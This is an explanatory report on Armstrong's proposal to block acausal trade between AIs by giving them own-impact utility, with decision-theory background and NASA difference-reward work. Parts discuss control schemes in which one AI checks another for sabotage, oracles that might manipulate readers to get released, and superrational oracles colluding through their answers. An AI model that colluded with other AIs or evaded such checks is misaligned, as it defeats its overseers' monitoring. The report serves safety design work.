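# Agents that value their own impact instead of outcomes: how the change blocks cooperation and how it goes wrong

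## Background: why AIs that never meet might cooperate, and why a designer might want to stop them

An artificial agent can have a goal about the world, such as a world with many paperclips. It can also have a goal about its own effect on the world, such as many more paperclips than there would have been without it. In March 2015 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested in a forum post, *Acausal trade barriers*, that designers could replace the first kind of goal with the second to prevent acausal trade. In acausal trade, two AIs that never meet or exchange a message help each other because each predicts that the other will do the same. It is called "acausal" because neither side's help causes the other's.

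Whether such cooperation makes sense is a question for decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes.

### Two kinds of goal

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Agents rarely know for certain what an act will lead to, so the usual advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Taking it has a utility of 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. The agent need not be selfish,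 because its utility function can give higher numbers to outcomes with more paperclips, or to outcomes in which other people get dinner.

An agent can value an outcome, or it can value its own effect on that outcome. For example, two volunteers might plan to pick litter off a beach. One wants the beach to be clean, and the other wants it to be cleaner than if she had stayed at home. If the neighbours clear the whole beach before either volunteer arrives, the first is satisfied, but the second would rather have found it dirty.

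The first volunteer has a plain utility function, one that depends only on what the world contains. The second has an own-impact utility function, which is plain utility minus the plain utility expected in a comparison world without her contribution. On an ordinary Saturday the two behave alike, since each picks up as much as she can. Agents with these two kinds of utility function behave differently in Armstrong's game, which begins with two AIs that have plain utility functions.

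### Clippy and Stapley

Clippy's utility goes up by 1 for every extra paperclip in the world, and Stapley's by 1 for every extra staple. Neither cares about the other's item, and nothing either does can affect the other. Each can cooperate by making 10 of the item the other values, or defect by making 1 of the item it values itself.

| | Stapley cooperates | Stapley defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Clippy cooperates** | Clippy 10, Stapley 10 | Clippy 0, Stapley 11 |
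| **Clippy defects** | Clippy 11, Stapley 0 | Clippy 1, Stapley 1 |

Armstrong gives only the two outcomes in which the AIs make the same choice, but the other two follow from his rules. If Clippy defects while Stapley cooperates, there are 11 paperclips (10 from Stapley and 1 from Clippy) and no staples.

This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Clippy's own choice affects only one paperclip, and the other ten depend on Stapley.

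Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best effects and treats other agents' choices as fixed unless its act causes them to change. If Stapley makes the ten paperclips, Clippy gets 11 by defecting and 10 by cooperating. If Stapley doesn't make them, Clippy gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So Clippy defects, Stapley defects for the same reason, and each ends up with 1 when both could have had 10 by cooperating.

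CDT recommends defecting even when the two players know that they think alike, as the "psychological twins" do in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. One twin's cooperation is excellent evidence that the other is cooperating too. But it doesn't cause the other to cooperate, because the players have no contact, and CDT holds that an agent should aim at good outcomes rather than signs of them.

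Functional decision theory (FDT) gives the opposite answer. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The agent should choose the output that would have the best results across every place the function is run or predicted. They compare two agents who reason alike to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator influences the other, but anyone who types the same sum into both expects the same answer. In their version of the dilemma, twins get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. An FDT agent cooperates because she sees that her twin reasons as she does and will reach the same decision, which leaves her a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,000.

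Clippy and Stapley are not quite twins, because they want different things. Armstrong stipulates that they are identical apart from their locations and their utility functions, and that both know all the facts of the game. That turns out to be enough. If one swaps the words "paperclip" and "staple", Clippy's problem becomes Stapley's problem, so a procedure that recommends cooperation to one recommends it to the other. The two mixed outcomes drop out as impossible, and of the two that remain, 10 is better than 1 for both. (Armstrong had in mind what he called "anthropic decision theories", rules for agents who may have counterparts deciding the same thing elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT came out two years later, but in this game the reasoning is the same.)

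Yudkowsky and Soares note that a less than perfect match between two agents weakens the link between their choices without removing it. Armstrong's payoffs can be used to calculate how close the match must be (own arithmetic). Let q be the probability that Stapley's choice matches Clippy's, whichever Clippy makes. Cooperating then has an expected utility of 10q, and defecting has q + 11(1 − q), which is 11 − 10q. An agent that reasons this way will therefore cooperate if q is above 0.55, which is only somewhat better than a coin toss.

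Philosophers have not settled which theory is right, and much of the argument has been about Newcomb's Problem. An agent can take a closed box alone or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both. CDT recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box. Yet the people who take one box get rich. Causal decision theorists reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the problem is unusual and rewards irrationality. They can even grant that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to take one box before the prediction is made, and still hold that taking one box is irrational.

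Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the problem is rigged. A predictor who paid only agents that pick the alphabetically first option would be rewarding a silly method. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to what she expects the agent to do, however it decides, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box. This seems a fair answer, though it won't persuade someone who thinks a choice should be judged only by its effects.

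### Superrationality and acausal trade

The case for cooperating with someone who reasons as you do is older than FDT. Hofstadter named this behaviour "superrationality" in a *Scientific American* column of June 1983, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). Superrational players cooperate because they see that they are all in the same position and that whatever is rational for one of them is rational for all. Each player must be rational, and must also count on the others to be rational and to count on everyone else in turn.

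Hofstadter knew that this sounded like voodoo, and he answered with an example from arithmetic. Two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the country who divide 507 by 13 will both write down 39 without any telepathy. If one of them first gets 49 and then corrects the mistake, she changes her belief about what the other child wrote, but she doesn't imagine that her correction changed the other child's paper.

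Hofstadter also tested the idea by asking twenty friends to play a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which each made a single choice to cooperate or defect that applied against all nineteen others. Two cooperators would get $3 each from their pairing, two defectors would get $1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator would get $5 and leave the cooperator with nothing. Everyone would have earned $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15. One defector, Sidney Nagel, lost sleep over the decision. He wanted to cooperate but arrived at the CDT argument on his own, that he couldn't justify cooperating because his choice would not affect anyone else's. The cooperators disappointed Hofstadter too, since one had flipped a coin and another didn't want to go on record in an international journal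 as a defector.

So superrationality is a poor description of what clever people do, but it might describe some machines better. Hofstadter's friends had only his word that the others were "about equally bright", whereas two copies of one program would run the same procedure, and each might have the information that the other is a copy.

Acausal trade extends the idea to agents that need not be alike. It depends on prediction, as in Newcomb's Problem, where the predictor has a good model of the agent without being her twin. An agent might work out which other agents are likely to exist somewhere, what they want, and which of them would help an agent that helped them. It then does something for those agents, expecting them to reason the same way about it. Because there is no contract and no chance to retaliate, each side relies on the other's ability to predict whether it would cheat.

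The agents can cooperate without being sure that their partners exist. Suppose Clippy assigns probability r to Stapley's existence and is confident that Stapley, if it exists, will choose as Clippy does. Cooperating has an expected utility of 10r, while defecting yields 1 paperclip whether or not Stapley exists. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected utility whenever r is above one in ten (this report's calculation, using Armstrong's payoffs).

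This game makes such cooperation look easier than it is. There is only one possible partner, its goal is known, and the rules set the terms of the deal at ten for ten. An agent trying to trade across a large universe would have to guess who its partners were and what they wanted, and then arrive at the same idea of a fair exchange without bargaining. A causal decision theorist would say that it shouldn't try. In *Acausal trade barriers*, Armstrong admits to being "still quite confused by acausal trade", and says that he is replacing it with a simpler decision problem that he understands much better. His claim that he can break such cooperation therefore depends on the simpler problem being a good analogue of acausal trade.

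### Why a designer would want the cooperation to fail

A designer doesn't have to decide whether acausal trade is rational. It is enough to worry that a capable AI might engage in it.

The deal is good for Clippy and Stapley, but some proposals for controlling AIs work only if the AIs won't make deals. Armstrong explains that many of the ideas he was publishing at the time required AIs to be antagonistic towards each other, or at least hypothetically antagonistic towards other AIs that might not exist. Suppose a designer has one AI look for sabotage in another's work and rewards it for each discovery. This does little good if each AI can predict that the other would keep quiet in its position. Cutting the connection between them doesn't help, because they can cooperate without communicating.

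Other proposals need AIs to be indifferent more than they need them to be rivals. In *A counterfactual and hypothetical note on AI safety design*, Armstrong parodied his own work as a string of AIs in which A is indifferent to the existence of B and creates a C that believes D does not exist. In the real proposals, each kind of indifference is meant to remove a motive, but a trading partner can restore that motive by offering something in return.

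The clearest example is the counterfactual oracle. An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. People act on its answers, so an oracle with goals in the outside world could try to achieve them by writing answers that manipulate its readers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) look for a design that would be safe even if the oracle were arbitrarily intelligent and some possible answer would persuade people to release it.

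Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove the motive to manipulate. If that were all, though, it would also remove any motive to be accurate. Their solution is to reward the oracle only in rare cases, which they call erasures, where nobody ever sees the answer. It works as follows:

1. The oracle gives its answer, o, to a question about some measurable quantity F, such as a share price in three months' time.
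2. Usually there is no erasure. The oracle shuts down at once with a reward of zero, and people then read the answer.
3. Occasionally there is an erasure. The answer stays hidden, an automatic system waits to see what F turns out to be, and the oracle gets a reward according to how close it came.

The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule that makes it best to report one's true expectation of F. The oracle therefore does best by reporting the value it expects F to have given that nobody reads the answer. A manipulative message earns it nothing, because the oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads the message.

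The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its prediction, which can differ slightly from what happens when people do see it. Armstrong and O'Rourke show this with a small neural network that they trained to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Predictions that people could see partly fulfilled themselves. For example, a company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 after people saw the network's prediction of 6. The network learned only from cases where its prediction was erased. Its error fell to zero in those cases but stayed above zero in the rest.

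All this depends on the oracle having no stake in a world where people read its answer. The reasoning seems sound for a single oracle with a scoring system it cannot tamper with. But Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after an erasure nobody should put the same question to a second oracle, because the first would foresee this and predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. This problem arises even if the oracles don't cooperate. In 2019 Armstrong described a worse problem in *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*. Superrational oracles could arrange rewards for one another through the messages that people do read, and his 2015 barrier would not stop them.

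## Subtracting the world without the agent

Armstrong's barrier in *Acausal trade barriers* depends on the events that turn the AIs on. He supposes that Clippy runs only if an event, X, happens, and that X is almost certain. A similar event, Y, turns Stapley on. Since both events are nearly certain, they make no practical difference to the original game, and two AIs with plain utility functions still cooperate.

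Armstrong then replaces Clippy's plain utility, p, with an own-impact utility:

p′ = p − E(p | not-X)

In the formula p′ = p − E(p | not-X), p is the number of paperclips in the world, and E(p | not-X) is the number expected if X had failed and the agent had never been turned on. If there are 11 paperclips and there would have been 10 anyway, p′ is 1. Stapley's utility, s, changes in the same way, to s′ = s − E(s | not-Y).

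### An event that might have failed

Armstrong tells Clippy to compare the real world with one in which a single physical event, X, went differently. Comparing it with a world "without Clippy" would require someone to define what counts as Clippy. A commenter, Transfuturist, objected that this moves the difficulty without removing it, because X has to be the activation of some particular agent. Armstrong replied that events are much easier to define than identities, and that X can be something like the press of a button, with a tiny chance that the press fails to turn the AI on. Anything the agent brings about after that counts as its impact, even if it happens after the agent is destroyed.

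*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) describes how to build such an event. The signal that turns the AI on travels along a wire that passes through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. The designers want to use the AI, so they will want that chance to be very small. It can't be zero, because E(p | not-X) is an average over the cases in which X fails, and there would be no such cases. As long as the chance is above zero, E(p | not-X) is the same whether the signal fails once in a thousand times or once in a billion.

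It helps that the failure is random, because a random blockage in a wire is not evidence about anything else. If the signal could fail only in a power cut that also stopped every paperclip factory in the region, the never-on world would be short of paperclips for reasons unrelated to Clippy, and Clippy would get credit for the factories' output. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that one could also replace ordinary conditional probability with a causal or counterfactual supposition, though for simplicity they don't. They add that people who found the AI still off would probably try again. This is one of several difficulties in choosing a baseline, and for now it is simplest to assume that nobody tries again.

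Their paper uses the never-on world for nearly the opposite purpose. They want an AI that does its task and disturbs little else, so they subtract a penalty that grows with the difference between the world with the AI on and the world with it off. Clippy's p′ rewards a difference, as long as the difference is more paperclips. The barrier may stop Clippy from trading, but it doesn't make Clippy less ambitious.

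### The game with own-impact utilities

Armstrong works out p′ for the two outcomes where the AIs make the same choice. The other two rows of this table are this report's own calculations from his payoffs.

| Clippy | Stapley | Paperclips (p) | Paperclips in the never-on world | p′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| cooperates | defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| defects | cooperates | 11 | 10 | 1 |
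| defects | defects | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With plain utility, Clippy was choosing between 10 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. With p′, it gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever Stapley does, so it defects. Stapley defects for the same reason, and the world ends up with one paperclip and one staple.

The strength of the correlation between the two AIs also stops mattering. Suppose Stapley's choice matches Clippy's with probability 0.8. With plain utility, cooperating is worth 8 to Clippy and defecting is worth 3. But the expected number of paperclips in the never-on world is 8 if Clippy's policy is to cooperate and 2 if its policy is to defect. After the subtraction, cooperating is worth 0 and defecting is worth 1, as before (own arithmetic).

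By their new standards, each AI gets 1 from mutual defection and would have got 0 from mutual cooperation, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Both have done badly only by the old standard, the number of paperclips and staples.

### Why the subtracted term is not a constant

Subtracting the same number from the utility of every outcome never changes what an agent should choose. If E(p | not-X) were such a number, Clippy would keep cooperating. But Armstrong writes that the term "feels like a constant, but isn't exactly".

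The reason is that Stapley can't see whether X happened. It decides by working out what an AI in Clippy's position would do, and it gets the same answer whether or not Clippy is running. If that answer is "cooperate", Stapley makes ten paperclips in the real world and would also have made ten in the never-on world, where its partner didn't exist. An FDT agent considering a policy of cooperating has to count both sets of ten. One raises p, and the other raises the term that Armstrong subtracts from p.

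*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) formalises this kind of reasoning. An FDT agent computes, in slightly simplified notation, E[U | do(rule)], the expected utility of fixing its decision rule at a given option. Applied to p′, this method gives a new value of E(p | not-X) for each option. The paper also notes that FDT needs something like a formal theory of logical causality, because in an ordinary model of physical causes the twin's policy does not follow from the agent's own. The barrier needs such a theory too, which seems tolerable because an agent that couldn't work out what its reasoning implies for Stapley would have had no reason to cooperate anyway.

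A designer could accidentally remove the barrier by calculating the subtracted term only once. Suppose she correctly predicts that the never-on world would contain 10 paperclips and enters 10 as a fixed value. Clippy then compares 10 − 10 = 0 for cooperating with 1 − 10 = −9 for defecting, and it cooperates (own arithmetic). For the barrier to work, Clippy must recalculate the never-on world for each policy it considers.

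### The general result for additive utility

None of this depends on the numbers in Armstrong's game. Suppose that p = f(a) + g(b), where f(a) is what Clippy's act, a, contributes and g(b) is what Stapley's act, b, contributes. Utility of this form is additive: each contribution is worth the same however much the other agent has contributed. Paperclips at one point each are the obvious case. The derivation goes as follows (own working):

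1. If Clippy is on and follows a policy of doing a, it expects f(a) + E[g(b) | a]. The second term is what it expects from Stapley given that policy, and it may depend on a strongly, weakly or not at all.
2. In the never-on world Clippy does nothing, but Stapley behaves exactly as it would have done otherwise. The expected total is f(no act) + E[g(b) | a].
3. Subtracting the second total from the first gives an expected p′ of f(a) − f(no act).

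Stapley's contribution no longer appears. f(no act) is a true constant because it is the same for every policy, so Clippy picks the act with the highest f(a). In Armstrong's game, f is 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating or doing nothing, which gives the last column of the table.

A CDT agent with plain utility makes the same choice, because it takes Stapley's contribution as fixed from the start and so picks the act with the highest f(a). If utility is additive and the partner can't see X, then an FDT agent with p′ chooses as a CDT agent with p would.

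Giving a CDT agent p′ changes nothing, because the agent treats Stapley's act as fixed in the never-on world too, which makes E(p | not-X) a constant. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) compares people who want the world to be better with people who want to make it better than it would have been if they had done nothing. These two desires can lead to different acts when people are averse to the risk of making no difference, but, as with the CDT agent, they lead to the same acts when people simply maximise the expected difference. This holds only if what would have happened anyway doesn't depend on what the agent decides, and for an FDT agent it can.

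Readers of Armstrong's post noticed the resemblance to CDT. One of them, danieldewey, asked whether the device was a way to make an agent whose decision theory allows acausal trade act more like a CDT agent, and when the two would behave differently. Armstrong answered that they differ when the other agents can check whether the agent exists. Four years later, in *"Fully" acausal trade*, Armstrong (2019) wrote that his method works against a copy in the next universe but fails against a copy in the next room, with which the agent will interact after both have decided.

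Armstrong's reason for not simply building a CDT agent was that CDT is not stable, and that nobody is sure where an agent that starts with it would end up. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a 2021 forum post that cites the barrier, argues that a CDT agent able to rewrite itself would turn itself into one that accepts acausal deals, because CDT agents do worse than FDT agents on many decision problems. A Clippy with p′ has no such reason to rewrite itself, because it can already reason like an FDT agent and the deals are worth nothing to it. This holds under the assumptions of the derivation, but Stapley's contribution would no longer cancel if, for example, Clippy's own paperclips were worth less when Stapley had already made plenty.

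### How much the never-on world counts

It may seem odd that an event with a one-in-a-million chance of failing can change what Clippy does. A planner who had to choose Clippy's policy before anyone knew whether X would happen would calculate expected p′ like this (own working):

E(p′) = P(X) × E(p | X) + P(not-X) × E(p | not-X) − E(p | not-X)

Since P(not-X) − 1 is −P(X), the last two terms combine, and the result is

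E(p′) = P(X) × [E(p | X) − E(p | not-X)]

The never-on world therefore counts as much as the real one, but with the opposite sign. If the chance of failure is one in a million, plain utility gives the real world a weight of 0.999999 and the never-on world a weight of 0.000001, while own-impact utility gives them weights of 0.999999 and −0.999999. Making X even more certain moves the never-on world's own-impact weight closer to −1 rather than to 0.

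A commenter, mako yass, suspected that Armstrong had left out a probability weighting and asked whether the subtracted term should have been E(p | not-X) × P(not-X). That change would remove the barrier, although it looks more natural. With a failure chance of one in a million, the deduction for cooperating would be 0.00001 of a paperclip, so Clippy would compare 9.99999 with 1 and cooperate (own arithmetic). The barrier works only because the formula gives the never-on world a weight far larger than its probability.

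Once Clippy is running, it has no reason to regret the planner's choice or depart from it. Clippy then knows that X has happened, so its expected p′ is the part of the formula in square brackets. The planner's figure is that part multiplied by P(X), which is the same positive number for every option, so Clippy and the planner rank the options in the same order.

The negative weight also makes Clippy want the never-on world to have few paperclips, just as much as it wants the real world to have many. Greaves and colleagues describe a human version of this preference. Jon hears of a landslide in a neighbouring town. If it is severe, his help will save 6 more people and 14 will still die. If it is mild, his help will save 2 more and 1 will still die. Jon hopes that it is severe, because he would save more people. Greaves and colleagues say that this can't be pure benevolence, but that it might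 do no harm, because Jon can't control how bad the landslide is. He can only decide whether to help, and he helps either way.

Clippy's policy does affect the never-on world, through Stapley's prediction of it. Clippy can't exploit this in Armstrong's game, because Stapley treats both worlds alike, so any paperclip Clippy kept out of the never-on world would be missing from the real one too. But if Clippy found a way to reduce the number of paperclips in the never-on world alone, it would value each one lost there as much as a new one made in the real world.

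### Is the result trivial?

A reader named Petter objected that anyone who specifies the utility functions can make the agents cooperate or not. He pointed out that the original functions give the agents 10 if they cooperate and 1 if they don't. Armstrong then changes them to give 0 for cooperating and 1 for not cooperating, so the agents stop cooperating.

Armstrong replied that he wasn't removing the 10 by hand. The change removes any utility the agents gain from acausal trade, "whatever it is", but keeps what they gain by direct action. Petter asked whether that made the result tautologically true. Armstrong answered that all of maths is tautologically true, so he wasn't sure what Petter was arguing.

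I think one has to separate the game from the formula here. Petter is right about the game.

The four payoffs make it obvious that the agents will defect, and a designer who knew the deal in advance could have written those payoffs down directly. The advantage of Armstrong's formula is that it works without knowledge of the deal. Suppose a designer instead deducts 10 points by hand whenever Clippy cooperates, and some partner is willing to make 1,000 paperclips in return for Clippy's help. Clippy would still come out 990 ahead and would take the deal. With Armstrong's formula, the never-on world gains the same 1,000 paperclips, so the profit is again zero (own arithmetic). The designer doesn't have to know who the partners are or what they might offer, which she has no way of finding out in acausal trade.

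The more serious version of Petter's complaint is that the assumptions may already contain the conclusion. Armstrong's joke about maths doesn't answer this, and to some extent the complaint is right. The formula removes the gains from trade and keeps the gains from direct action when utility is additive and partners can't see X. Armstrong states the claim without these conditions, though he does qualify it by saying that the agents "roughly" end up focusing on direct action. We can't tell from the algebra whether real cases meet the conditions.

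Another commenter, JoshuaZ, doubted the symmetry of the game. Staples and paperclips take different resources, he argued, so two real AIs would never be in mirror-image positions. Armstrong replied that he had assumed symmetry to get a kind of acausal trade he could model, and had then broken the trade while preserving the symmetry, which seemed to imply that the method would work in general. This argument is rather weak, because a method that works in a symmetrical case might depend on the symmetry. The additive derivation supports him better, because it does not depend on what Stapley wants, how it reasons or how much it can make, and so applies however different the two agents are.

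### When only one agent has the barrier

A designer will usually control one AI but not its possible partners. Suppose Clippy has p′ while Stapley keeps its plain utility s. Clippy defects because its reasons for defecting don't involve Stapley's goals. Stapley's choice depends on what it knows.

If Stapley knows about the change, it defects too, because the argument for cooperating relied on the two AIs having mirror-image problems. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes a similar case, in which an FDT agent stops cooperating when it faces an agent that doesn't share its decision function, such as a CDT agent. Clippy may still share Stapley's way of reasoning, but it now behaves as a CDT agent would, so Stapley can only choose between 0 staples and 1.

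If Stapley doesn't know this, it keeps cooperating, and the world ends up with 11 paperclips and no staples. Clippy has in effect cheated Stapley, but not out of greed, since Stapley's ten paperclips add nothing to p′.

Between these extremes, suppose Stapley assigns probability m to Clippy having the barrier and expects an unmodified Clippy to make the same choice as Stapley. Cooperating is then worth 10(1 − m) and defecting is worth 1, so Stapley cooperates as long as m is below 0.9 (own arithmetic). This matches the threshold for a partner that might not exist, which needed a probability of existing above 0.1, because a partner with the barrier is worth no more to Stapley than no partner.

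Transfuturist asked whether the other agents could check which utility function an agent had, "because otherwise the point seems moot". Armstrong replied that they could have a probability estimate over it, as in all acausal trade. A designer who only wants her own AI to refuse deals doesn't need the others to check, because Clippy refuses regardless of what Stapley believes. The check matters to anyone who hopes that Stapley will stop cooperating too. A barrier in Clippy alone can't be relied on to make Stapley stop, and it doesn't affect Stapley's deals with others.

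### What the barrier does to other traders

The day after *Acausal trade barriers* appeared, Armstrong asked, half seriously, whether he had put massive tariffs on the whole acausal trade network. He had vaguely supposed until then that all agents might turn themselves into acausal traders. If a simple patch could prevent this, there might be far fewer traders than he had thought. Acausal trade depends on what agents expect of each other, so agents that expect fewer partners will trade less, and agents that anticipate this will trade less too.

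One reader thought any tariff would be small, because not much of this trade was happening yet and the idea shouldn't change most people's estimates much. He said the idea might even increase trade by helping everyone understand the subject sooner. In the long run, he thought, everyone would presumably work everything out, and the post would have made no difference.

Armstrong formalized the question mathematically in his 2017 series of posts *Acausal trade*, which considers agents who are in separate rooms, never interact, and can't be sure whether the others exist. Each agent can give up some of its own utility to raise another's. He leaves out infinite worlds and bargaining, and treats a fair deal as one that benefits both sides equally.

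Suppose two agents can each raise the other's utility, but helping gets harder as it goes on. Once an agent has raised the other's utility by x, raising it further lowers the agent's own utility by x per unit. Raising the other's utility by x therefore lowers its own by x²/2 in total. If both agents certainly exist, each should raise the other's utility by 1. Each then loses 1/2, gains 1 and ends up 1/2 better off.

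Now suppose that each agent knows it exists and thinks the other exists with probability q. Under a policy of giving x, each agent loses x²/2 and receives x with probability q, so the best policy is to give x = q. Each agent then loses q²/2 and expects to receive q × q, for an expected net gain of q²/2. Armstrong calls this the "double decrease" because, when q falls, an agent is less likely to have a partner and any partner gives less.

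A barrier affects the other traders the same way a lower q does, because they gain no more from a partner that won't trade than from one that doesn't exist. If both agents were certain to exist but each had a 50% chance of having the barrier, an agent without it would expect to gain 1/8 instead of 1/2 (own arithmetic). Halving the number of willing partners would therefore remove three-quarters of the gain.

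The loss is sometimes smaller. If the traders know exactly how many of them there are, and helping one doesn't make it easier to help another, an agent with n partners gains n/2. Losing a partner then reduces its gain by only that partner's share. If helping one does make it easier to help another, the double decrease returns, because a larger network can use its efforts more efficiently.

Armstrong's post can have had little effect on distant traders, who cannot read it and can only estimate how often designers in general install barriers. It could only change the estimate made by people here, who had learned that a barrier was easier to build than they had thought. But Armstrong allowed that there might be so many possible agents that a lot of acausal trade would go on anyway.

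## The same subtraction used to make agents cooperate

Sixteen years before Armstrong proposed his barrier, Wolpert and Tumer, at NASA's Ames Research Center, used almost the same subtraction to make agents work as a team. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999) is about how to run large systems, such as a group of planetary rovers or a data network, in which every part learns for itself and nobody directs the whole. The designer has a score for the whole system, G, and must decide what reward to give each learner.

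They proposed rewarding each agent with G minus the value G would have had without that agent. They named this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never been born. Later researchers usually call it a difference reward.

### Why the reward points the right way

Suppose two robots are mapping a floor. Each covers 10 cells, but they share 4 of them, so together they cover 16. Without one robot, the other would still cover 10, so each robot's difference reward is 16 − 10 = 6. If one robot moves so that they no longer overlap, G rises to 20 and that robot's difference reward rises to 10 (own arithmetic). If it were instead rewarded one point for each cell it covers, its reward would stay at 10 and it would have no reason to move.

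The team's score and the robot's reward both went up by 4, and they had to. Let a be the robot's act and b its teammates' acts. The difference reward is

D = G(a, b) − G(no act, b)

If the robot changes its action while its teammates keep theirs, the second term stays the same, so D changes by the same amount as G. Wolpert and Tumer call a system "factored" when a change in any one agent's action alone raises that agent's reward exactly when it raises G.

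Rewarding every agent with G itself would also satisfy this condition, but the reward would be noisy. In a team of a hundred robots, one that removes an overlap of 4 cells may see G fall by 50 because other robots wandered off, and it will learn that removing the overlap was harmful. Cells that distant robots cover count in both terms of D and cancel, so the robot's reward mostly reflects its own actions.

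The designer has some freedom in what to subtract. According to *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, G minus any quantity that doesn't depend on the agent's own move is factored. One variant, which *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls the "Aristocrat" utility, compares the agent's act with its average act instead of with its absence. This variant is easier to learn from but harder to calculate.

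In a factored system, each agent improves G given what the others are doing, so the team may settle at a point where no agent can raise G by changing alone, even though several changing together could. Wolpert and Tumer prove only that such points are local maxima of G.

Their comparison world is also cruder than Armstrong's. He supposes that the switch-on event failed and asks what would have followed. They take the record of what happened, set the agent's part of it to zero, along with anything the agent affected, and recalculate G without asking how the other agents would have reacted. If the second robot had been alone, it might have covered some of the first one's cells, but the difference reward doesn't account for this. The omission makes the reward easy to compute, because the designer needs only the record and the formula for G.

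### Choosing a night at the bar

Wolpert and Tumer tested the idea on a version of the economist Brian Arthur's El Farol bar problem. Every week, each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights to go to a bar. The bar is dull with too few visitors and unpleasant with too many, so a night with x visitors adds x·e^(−x/6) to the score. That amount is highest when x is 6. Six visitors every night would take only 42 agents, so the best arrangement puts 6 agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh.

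Each agent learned by keeping an estimate of the reward for every night and adjusting it after each visit. Wolpert and Tumer compared three rewards over 50 runs: the whole bar's score, an equal share of the score for the night the agent attended, and the difference reward. When all seven nights counted, agents rewarded with the whole bar's score took 6,500 weeks to reach the best arrangement, more than 30 times as long as agents with the difference reward. When only one night counted, they took 1,250 weeks, 5 times as long. Equal shares led to poor scores that got worse as the agents learned.

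The formula explains why equal shares fail. Each visitor's share is e^(−x/6), which is always larger on a quieter night. An agent in the crowd of 132 could get a share of 0.31 by joining a night that has 6 visitors. But a seventh visitor would lower that night's score from 2.21 to 2.18, so the difference reward for joining is about −0.03, while the reward for staying in the crowd is almost zero. Agents with equal shares keep moving to quieter nights until each night has 24, which makes the week's total 3.1 instead of 13.2 (own arithmetic).

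The difference reward leaves 132 agents in a very crowded bar with no incentive to go elsewhere. A designer can accept that in machines because, as Wolpert and Tumer put it, she chooses the agents' entire "psychology".

### A shortcut that slows everyone down

*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) applies the method to data networks of 5 to 18 routers. The standard approach sends each packet along the path that is fastest for that packet and ignores the delay this causes other traffic. As a result, adding a link can make the network slower, which is known as Braess' paradox.

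They illustrate the paradox with six drivers travelling between two towns. Each of the two routes has a narrow stretch, where a driver's delay is 10 times the number of drivers on it, and a wide stretch, where the delay is 50 plus the number of drivers on it. With three drivers on each route, everyone's total delay is 30 + 53 = 83. Then a shortcut opens between the routes, with a delay of 10 plus the number of drivers on it, which lets drivers use both narrow stretches and avoid both wide ones. Drivers switch to it until two are on each of the three possible paths, and everyone's total delay rises to 92.

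A difference reward would have stopped the first driver from switching. Taking the shortcut cuts his own cost from 83 to 81 but raises the total from 498 to 524. If he had stayed at home, the other five drivers' costs would have totaled 393, so he adds 105 to the total by keeping to his old route and 131 by taking the shortcut (own arithmetic).

In a simulation of the same network with a load of four, the new link raised the average cost per packet from 72.0 to 87.4 under shortest-path routing, but only from 72.3 to 73.4 with difference rewards. Across all the networks, costs were up to 32% higher under shortest-path routing than with difference rewards. The shortest-path routers had the advantage of being given the load on every router, which real routers don't have. The routers with difference rewards also had help. They used a very simple learning method, so Wolpert and Tumer had a version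 of the algorithm with full knowledge of the loads make some of the decisions. Without that help, they did worse than shortest-path routing on one of the larger networks.

### When the comparison leaves something out

The proof that D and G move together requires that the subtracted term not depend on the agent's action. Wolpert and Tumer ran a second bar experiment to test what happens when a designer gets this wrong. Some agents were leaders, each with two followers who had to attend on the night the leader chose.

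The paper's simplest illustration has two nights, 0 and 1. A leader and two followers score 1 if they all go on night 1 and 0 if they all go on night 0, so the leader should choose night 1. A correct comparison moves all three agents to night 0, so choosing night 1 earns 1 − 0 = 1. If the designer forgets about the followers and moves only the leader, the comparison world has the leader on night 0 and the followers on night 1. This can never happen, but the scoring formula still assigns it a number. If that number is 2 (this report's own figure), the leader gets 1 − 2 = −1 for choosing night 1 and 0 for choosing night 0, so it learns to choose night 0.

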